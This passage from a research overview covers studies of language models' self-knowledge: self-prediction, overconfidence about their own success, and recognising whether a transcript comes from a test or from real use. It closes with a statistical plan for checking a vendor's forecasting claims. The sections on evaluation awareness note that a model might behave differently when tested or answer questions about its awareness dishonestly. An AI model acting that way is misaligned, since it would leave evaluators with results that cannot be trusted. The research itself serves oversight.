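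#### Newer results

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them for the task. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The advantage seems to come from two of the four tasks. In the paper's table, the average self-prediction score is higher than the average of the ten listed models for predicting a word of the coming answer (55 against 52) and a choice in an ethical dilemma (69 against 62). It is lower for identifying which prompt produced an answer (39 against 43) and slightly lower for a word-guessing game.

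*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for a model's own explanations.

Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the change moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it moved it by at most 15. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Training improved the predictions, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. Both models had only about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might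 still have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. In Binder and colleagues' study, the weakest model, GPT-3.5, had almost no such advantage.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for such privileged access mixed.

#### Clues in the text

A model can also appear to know its internal state when it is only using clues available to anyone. In one test for this, a model writes a sentence and then reports its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares the model's report with the guess of another model that sees only the prompt and the sentence. The reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026).

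*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied an even simpler baseline to an earlier experiment, in which models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. The labels described how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B got 48% of one set of labels right. A simple classifier given only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57%. The classifier may have had more examples to learn from, but its success shows that the task didn't require access to internal states.

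#### Asking for probabilities

Binder and colleagues mainly measured accuracy. A proper score would also show whether a model can predict how much its answers vary. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, so a forecast of 70% for "a" would get a better proper score on average than one of 100%.

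### Forecasting its own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

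In a second experiment, the models had to act on their forecasts, and overconfidence reduced their profits. They could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, it declined more contracts and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and made almost no profit.

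*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks. Three models each attempted 100 software problems, which could take up to about 15 minutes. Separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, after reviewing the finished work, or after looking for bugs in it. They could read files but not run tests, which would have revealed the answer. The last two rows of the table follow from the true success rates.

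| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Brier score before the attempt | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after a review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score for always giving the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

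Lower scores are better, so the constant 50% forecast beat all of these forecasts. The true success rate is a harder baseline to beat. Nobody would know it exactly in advance, but a developer could estimate it from earlier tasks.

The forecasts still contained a little information about which tasks would succeed. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For forecasts made before the attempt, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

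The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it isn't a proper score. A model that gave a 99% chance of success to every attempt that succeeded and 98% to every attempt that failed would have a perfect AUROC and a very poor Brier score. If a model's ranking is good, a simple statistical correction can remove much of its overconfidence, but no such correction can make forecasts separate successes from failures if they don't already.

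Overconfidence was still common in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task description alone. The average forecast exceeded the true success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 and 41 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

#### Knowledge of the task or of itself

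A model that accurately forecasts its own success may only be recognising which tasks are hard, and these are often hard for other models too. One baseline would be another model's forecasts of the same attempts. If those are just as accurate, the first model has shown no special knowledge of itself.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried to separate several sources of apparent foresight. He trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of eventual success at every step of a task, with the Brier score as part of the reward. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, the AUROC of its forecasts rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85.

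| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Model after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained model in two of the three environments, probably because long attempts often fail. After adjusting statistically for these two clues, the trained model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, so it had learned something beyond them.

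In live tests, the trained model could recognise from its first step many of the tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Hathidara had chosen the comparison between attempts at the same task as the main measure in advance, as a preregistered hub evaluation would. Without it, the improvement in overall AUROC could easily have been mistaken for an ability to predict which individual attempts would succeed.

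### Recognising tests

If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. Researchers measure how well models can tell the two apart. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine models whether transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. The models achieved AUROCs of up to 0.83 (0.5 is chance), or up to 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

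Li and colleagues updated this test in September 2026 with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read a transcript and answered up to five yes-or-no or either-or questions about its origin. The model's score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

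The choice of questions affects the result. Needham and colleagues picked their questions for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set for each model from 20 questions. There are 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions, so the best one will partly reflect luck. They checked for this on separate transcripts from a smaller sample, and with enough questions the chosen sets did at least as well as the original questions for three of four models. The main results seem to include the transcripts used to choose the sets, which would slightly inflate them.

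How realistic a transcript looks also depends on which model wrote it. When six models judged real-use transcripts written by all six, every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. A test that takes its real conversations mainly from one model may therefore measure recognition of that model's style. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model under test, and they offer a statistical correction for cases where no such conversations exist.

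The source of each transcript is known, but the real-use transcripts come from public collections, and people who share their conversations may not be typical users. A company could run the test on its own traffic. A classifier that sees only surface features such as length and format, like the one Singh and colleagues used, would also be a useful comparison. If the classifier did as well as the model, the test would mostly measure how different the two collections look.

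### Base rates

The value of a detector depends on how common tests are. Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 conversations and is correct for 90% of the tests and 90% of the real conversations.

| | Half are tests | 1% are tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it calls tests | 4,500 | 90 |
| Real conversations it calls tests | 500 | 990 |
| Share of its "test" calls that are right | 90% | 8.3% |
| Brier score for always stating the share of tests | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
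| Best possible Brier score using the detector | 0.09 | 0.0092 |

The detector's AUROC is 0.9 in both cases, yet a "test" call is usually right in the first case and usually wrong in the second. Tests are so rare in the second case that someone who never said "test" would be right 99% of the time, more often than the detector.

The Brier score changes in the same way. When half the conversations are tests, the detector can reduce the score by 64% compared with the constant forecast. When 1% are tests, the reduction is at most 7%, and the detector achieves it only if it adjusts its probabilities to the lower rate. A detector that had learned from a balanced sample might still assign a 90% probability to each conversation it labels a test and 10% to the rest. Its Brier score would be 0.09, about nine times worse than that of a constant 1% forecast.

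Tests make up 55% of Li and colleagues' sample. The AUROC is a sensible choice for comparing models on such a sample, partly because it doesn't change if asking about tests makes a model rate every transcript as more likely to be a test by the same amount. But it can't show how often a model would be right in ordinary use. To measure that, an evaluation would also need a realistic share of tests and a stated probability for each conversation.

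### What a hub would add

A hub for testing self-knowledge could give each model tasks written after its release, collect the forecasts before running any of the tasks, and have an outside group do the scoring. It would record the exact version of each model and publish every set of questions that researchers tried, including those that worked badly. These are proposals, but existing studies contain parts of them, such as Hathidara's choice of a main measure in advance.

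Such a hub could collect outcomes faster than FluSight, because a model's answer or the result of a coding task often arrives within minutes. Organisers could gather thousands of outcomes without waiting for a winter to pass. They could also run the same frozen version of the model for the forecast and the outcome, which most epidemic hubs can't do.

A model can change the answers it is predicting, whereas a flu forecaster can't change the number of hospital admissions. If the model sees its earlier prediction, it can make the prediction come true by repeating it. Binder and colleagues avoided this by asking for the prediction and the answer in separate conversations. They also checked whether training had made the models' behaviour more predictable, and the advantage remained after they adjusted for that.

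### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model's responses may not reveal all the information it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared six models' responses with their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations alone. Yet for every model, more than 93% of 3,000 responses contained no sign that the model had detected a test.

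This result shows that counting spontaneous remarks could miss a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the models recognized the tests without mentioning it. Test prompts often differ from ordinary ones in topic and format, and a classifier could pick up those differences even if the model never connected them with testing. Singh and colleagues point out that information can be present in a model's internal states without the model having any representation of those states.

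Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked, because asking directly should reveal more. This holds only if the model answers honestly, and neither they nor earlier researchers had tested whether it does. Badly chosen questions can also hide an ability. Using the same fixed set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

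A proper score doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants a good score. Hathidara made the score part of the model's reward in training, which gives it a reason to forecast well. But training also changes the model, so the result applies to the trained version and may not show what the original knew.

Once the tester has ruled out leaks and clues, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because a model can't raise its score by withholding information. In backtests, however, a poor result is usually more trustworthy than a good one. A score far below chance would also be informative, because a model with an AUROC of 0.2 separates tests from real use as well as one with 0.8 but reverses the labels.

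A score near chance is the hardest to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, the questions may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have answered dishonestly. Trying several sets of questions and examining the model's activations, if its developer allows it, would make a finding of "no awareness" more believable but would not prove it.

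## A worked plan for testing a forecasting claim

Suppose a vendor tells an insurer that its AI system "matches top human forecasters". The insurer wants forecasts of strikes, sanctions and port closures up to three months ahead, and it can refuse to buy until the system passes a test. A convincing test would take about 400 new questions and eight months, and even then could show only that the system is at most slightly worse than those forecasters. A regulator checking the vendor's advertising could use the same plan.

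### Turning the claim into a number

"Top human forecasters" could mean the best individual or the combined forecast of a panel, and "matches" leaves unclear how large a gap is allowed. The insurer could replace the vendor's sentence with a testable claim that, on new questions about the insurer's subjects, the system's average head-to-head score against the median of ten professional forecasters is above −3. A score of −3 corresponds to assigning about 3% less probability than the median to the actual outcome.

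The rest of the plan settles what the two sides could otherwise argue about later.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Questions | yes-or-no questions on strikes, sanctions and port closures, from an outside question writer |
| Horizons | one to three months |
| Human side | median of ten professionals, with at least eight answering each question |
| Main score | average head-to-head score |
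| Pass mark | the whole 95% interval lies above −3 |
| Baselines | past frequency of such events; a standard language model with a short prompt; the market price, if there is one |
| Exclusions | questions that a participant could influence, or that turn out to have no clear answer |
| Missing forecasts | count as 50% |
| Entries | one system, in one version |

The market price is there because a system can score well by copying it, as the ForecastBench results showed.

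The insurer should register the plan before anyone writes the questions. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues offer a two-part form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Researchers fill in the first part, which covers the outcome, data, metrics and baselines, before they train a model. They fill in the second part, which describes the finished model and any changes to the first part, before the final test. Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted time-stamp these documents and can keep them private until the researchers release them.

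When Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students, three of the students said they would respond to a disappointing test result with steps that reused the test data. None was trying to cheat, but a vendor with a contract at stake has a much stronger reason to look for a more favorable scoring method.

### Choosing the questions

The vendor shouldn't write the questions, and neither should anyone at the insurer who has already argued for buying the system. Taking questions from existing platforms would take less work, but they reflect what the platforms' users enjoy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that Polymarket leans towards sports and cryptocurrency prices, and that Manifold has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?"

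Another flaw in the gym question is that its author can decide the answer. Business questions can have the same flaw. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. That was a fair question for most entrants, but an entry from OpenAI should get no credit for it. The insurer should therefore exclude questions about the vendor, its investors, its customers and the insurer itself.

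A forecast can also change the outcome when people act on it. If the insurer reads that a port has a 70% chance of closing and stops covering ships that call there, traffic will fall and the port may close as a result. If the port's managers read the same forecast and settle a strike, a good forecast will look wrong. During the test, the forecasts should stay sealed from everyone who could act on them, including the insurer's own underwriters.

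The plan should score each question only after its scheduled date, even if everyone already knows the answer. A question about whether a port will close by June can resolve "yes" in April but can't resolve "no" until June, so scoring questions as they resolve favors forecasters who gave high probabilities. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about events that each have a 20% chance of happening within ten years. After one year, about two have resolved, both as "yes", and a forecaster who said 50% to everything scores better than one who correctly said 20%.

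### How many questions

The number of questions needed depends on how much the head-to-head score varies between questions. The spring 2026 FutureEval contest gives a rough estimate of that variation. Across its 99 questions, the 95% interval for the gap between the bots and the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

- Half the width of the interval is (2.37 + 4.87) ÷ 2 = 3.62.
- For 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.984 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 3.62 ÷ 1.984 = 1.825.
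- The standard deviation for a single question is 1.825 × √99, or about 18.2 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap between two systems that answer the same questions. In its simplest form, for a gap of d points, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.2² ÷ d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 100 questions. Detecting a gap of 1.25 points, the size of the professionals' lead in spring, takes about 1,650.

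This calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that the vendor's system differs from the professionals about as much as the combined forecast of ten good bots did. The second assumption may be optimistic. For the mid-2025 contest, when the bots were worse, the same steps give a standard deviation of about 42 points, so detecting a 5-point gap would take about 550 questions. The insurer could run a pilot with 50 questions to get its own figure.

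It should then set the number of questions and not change it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug companies, warns that changing the sample size midway can substantially raise the risk of a false pass. This can happen even if the people who change it don't know which side is ahead.

If the system gives different answers to the same question, the tester can run it several times on each question and average the scores, which removes some of the noise. The insurer should allow the forecasts to be averaged before scoring only if the version on sale also averages them. Otherwise the test would measure a different product, because an averaged forecast always scores at least as well on the logarithmic scale as the single runs do on average.

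### Setting the margin in advance

A vendor could pass a badly designed test by using few questions. With 20 questions and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval would extend about 8.5 points each way, so a system that scored 8 points worse than the professionals would show "no significant difference" from them.

A bigger test can't prove that the gap is zero either. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can do that short of measuring every possible case. A test can only show that the gap is smaller than some amount, which the insurer has to choose. Statisticians call this amount an equivalence margin, or a non-inferiority margin if only a deficit matters. The insurer needs only a non-inferiority margin, because it wouldn't mind if the system outperformed the professionals.

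The spring interval rules out a deficit of 5 points, because its lower end is −4.87, but not a deficit of 3. Some equivalence tests use a 90% interval instead, which here would run from about −4.3 to 1.8 and lead to the same conclusions. A bot maker who chose the margin after seeing the result could pick 5 and declare that the bots had matched the professionals, while someone who had registered a margin of 3 would have to call the result inconclusive.

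Researchers often choose a margin according to what they can feasibly test. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, says feasibility is often the strongest influence on the effect sizes they can study. The European Medicines Agency rejects this approach for medicines. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a harmful loss of effect, the agency wants the company to admit it and not to pick "an arbitrary achievable margin". The insurer will have to rely on the forecasts, so it should follow the agency.

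One way to choose the margin is to look at how existing bots score. In the spring 2026 contest, the top individual bot scored about 4.5 points below the professionals. A margin of 5 points would therefore count a system only as good as that bot as matching the professionals, while a margin of 3 would not.

The table shows how many independent questions would give the vendor an 80% chance of passing, with a standard deviation of 18.2.

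| Margin | If the system equals the professionals | If it is really 1.25 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 100 | about 180 |
| 3 points | about 290 | about 850 |

A system that is slightly worse than the professionals, but well within the margin, could easily fail a test with 290 questions. Its vendor may fairly ask for a longer test and pay for it.

A poor test helps a vendor that only has to show similarity. If nearly every question has an obvious answer, all the forecasters will say 2% or 98% and get similar scores. The European Medicines Agency regards this as the crucial difference between trials meant to show similarity and trials meant to show that one drug is better, where poor sensitivity doesn't make a false success more likely. Its preferred safeguard, where ethics allow, is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. The standard language model in the insurer's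 plan serves the same purpose as the placebo group. If the professionals don't clearly beat it, the questions were too easy or too random, and the vendor's pass is little evidence that it forecasts as well as they do.

### Related questions

The insurer could reach 300 questions quickly by listing 30 ports and asking about ten of each port's possible troubles. But a single dockers' strike might settle all ten questions about a port. If each event has m questions, and the score gaps for any two of them have correlation r, then n questions are worth only about

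n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, 300 questions are worth 81. With two per event, they are worth about 230.

The correlation that matters is between the gaps in score, and it can be low even if the outcomes are correlated. If the system and the professionals agree about the strike, its outcome affects both scores equally and cancels out of the gaps. But if the system puts the chance of a strike at 70% and the professionals put it at 40%, the strike's outcome will shift all ten gaps in the same direction.

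Treating related questions as independent can make a test look much more precise than it is. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated this way, so the test was only about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

In its 2024 contests, Metaculus gave related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically linked questions had a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so three linked questions together counted as 1.5 questions, and 64 counted as about six. The weights changed the rankings a good deal, moving one bot up from 13th to 6th and another down from 18th to 36th. Metaculus admits that the choice of weights is partly subjective, which is a good reason to fix them before the questions open.

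The insurer can also avoid the formula by resampling whole events:

1. Put all the questions that depend on the same event into one group.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real test.
3. Calculate the average gap for the questions drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For weekly forecasts, such as those of hospital admissions, the groups would be weeks, with all the states in a week kept together. If a bad week tends to follow a bad week, the groups should be blocks of several weeks.

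This method needs plenty of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a study of language-model tests, warns that such intervals are too narrow when there are few groups. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) may have had this problem with a 36-month test. Its ordinary interval, −0.023 to 0.282, included zero, but the interval from six-month blocks, 0.039 to 0.228, did not. The paper attributes the difference to a slight tendency for good months to follow bad ones, but still treats the result with caution. Only six such blocks fit into 36 months, so the narrower interval deserves little trust. The insurer should spread its questions over at least 100 separate events, and preferably more.

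### One entry, and a record of what it was

A system that is really 3 points worse than the professionals, exactly at the margin, has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the vendor enters ten such systems and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Related systems make related errors, which lowers that chance, but the vendor can make them differ on purpose. One version could assume in every answer that a ceasefire will hold and another that it will collapse, so one of the two will score very well. *Pitfalls* describes this kind of bet as a way to top a benchmark without forecasting well.

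Existing contests differ on how many entries they allow. Metaculus's general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once. Its 2026 bot contest allowed one prize-eligible bot per user, yet two bots from the company Preseen finished in the spring top ten. ECMWF lets each team in its weather contest use up to three models, according to *Submitting Forecasts*. The simplest rule for the insurer is to allow one entry, which the vendor names before the first question opens.

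An insurer that tests five vendors has the same problem, because luck probably contributed to the best vendor's score. Holm's method, a standard correction, requires the smallest p-value to be below a fifth of the usual limit, the next below a quarter, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

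The vendor could also pay for several tests and publish only the one it passed. Registering tests publicly makes this harder, because readers can look for tests that began but never produced a report.

The entry's record should include the language model's version, the prompts, the search tools, the number of runs and any step where a person can intervene. In its 2024 rules, Metaculus let developers improve their bots during a contest, but treated tuning a bot to open or upcoming questions as putting a human in the loop. The insurer needs a stricter rule because it is buying one product. If the vendor changes anything after the start, the changed system counts as a new entry with no results yet. The vendor should agree to a code inspection. It should also save the version label that the model's provider returns with each answer, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

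### Locking the forecasts

The easiest way to lock forecasts is to send them to someone else by a deadline. Epidemic hubs use a public repository for this. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub Europe's *Preparing to submit* limits each model to one submission a week, between Thursday and Monday.

The insurer's forecasts have to stay secret for a while, so the vendor could publish a hash of the forecast file at the deadline and the file itself after the outcome. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone can then check that the published file matches the earlier hash.

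Publishing a hash of the forecast file has two weak points. If the file contains only a whole-number percentage, it has just 101 possible contents, so an outsider could calculate all 101 hashes and find the forecast. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. A vendor could also publish one hash for "yes" and another for "no", then reveal only the right one. The plan must therefore allow exactly one hash per round and count a hash as a missing forecast if the vendor never reveals the file behind it.

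### The human side

The professionals should answer the same questions as the system, in the same period and from the same background text, and both sides' forecasts should lock at the same hour. If the system answers two days later, it may have read that the union has called off the strike. Neither side should see the other's forecasts, since a system with web access could copy them.

If the professionals want to use AI tools, the insurer should probably allow any except the vendor's system, since the professionals would use such tools if the insurer hired them. This makes the test harder for the vendor, and the report should say so.

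Missing forecasts can make two sides look more alike than they are. Suppose the system averages −5 on the 80 questions it answers and skips 20. If the tester counts the skipped questions as ties, the average becomes −4. Leaving them out would let the system avoid hard questions without penalty. The European Medicines Agency insists that the treatment of missing data in an equivalence trial must not favour similarity. Counting a missing answer as 50% usually meets this requirement. If the professionals gave 90% to what happened, the vendor's system scores 59 points below them on that question, which lowers its average over 400 questions by 0.15 points.

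If fewer than eight professionals answer a question, the tester excludes it from both sides' scores. The tester should decide this from the number of answers alone, before seeing the answers themselves.

### Resolving and publishing

Two people who haven't seen the forecasts should separately resolve each question from the source named in advance, and a third should settle disagreements. Software could do this more cheaply, but *Pitfalls* cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method. Even a few errors matter on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the system gives an event a 99% chance, the professionals give it 98%, and it happens. If the resolver wrongly records a "no", the system scores 69 points below the professionals, even though its forecast was slightly better.

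When the test ends, the tester should publish the questions, every forecast with its time stamp, the resolutions, the scoring code and a list of departures from the plan. The contract should require this whatever the result, because a vendor that could block publication would do so after failing the test.

### What it costs in time

With a 3-point margin, the insurer needs about 290 independent questions. If it asks two questions per event, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, it needs 377. It should add some to allow for questions that turn out to be unclear, for a total of about 400.

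| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Writing and registering the plan | 4 |
| Asking 25 questions a week | 16 |
| Waiting for the last questions to resolve | 13 |
| Checking and publishing | 3 |
| Total | 36 |

The pilot would add about three months if its questions have similar horizons. The ten professionals would make 4,000 forecasts, which would take 2,000 hours at half an hour each. At the pace of the spring FutureEval contest, where they answered 99 questions in 14 weeks, just asking the questions would take more than a year.

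The insurer can save money by screening vendors first. Metaculus runs automated two-week contests with about 60 questions each. These have no professional panel and too few questions to establish a match, but a vendor that does badly in several of them isn't worth eight months of testing.

The vendor will probably be selling a newer version by the time the report comes out, but the result applies to the version tested. The insurer could ask the vendor to run both versions side by side on another 100 questions, which would detect a large deterioration but not a small one.

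### Claims about horizons of years

If the vendor claims to match experts on events five years ahead, a direct test takes five years. A backtest isn't a good substitute, because a current model's training data may include the outcomes. Metaculus has said that its method doesn't show whether the best forecasters on one-year questions can be trusted on 100-year questions.

The insurer can still learn something sooner by asking about the same subjects at one, three, six and twelve months and comparing both sides with the past frequency of such events at each horizon. If the system's advantage over that baseline has disappeared by twelve months, the insurer has little reason to expect it to return at five years. If the advantage remains, it is more plausible that the system can forecast further ahead, though nobody has tested that.

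Comparing the system with the baseline matters more here than comparing it with people, because at a horizon of several years the professionals may do no better than the past frequency. A system that only repeats that frequency would then match them.

Both sides can lock their five-year forecasts now, along with forecasts for each year in between. If the five-year question is whether a shipping route will lose half its traffic, the yearly questions can be about how much it has lost so far. Each year's result shows whether the forecasts are on course, although a system could be right about the first two years and miss a war in the fourth. The contract could let the buyer withhold part of the price until those results arrive. Until then, the vendor should advertise accuracy only over the horizon that the test covered, such as "matched a panel of ten professionals to within 3 points on questions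 up to three months ahead".
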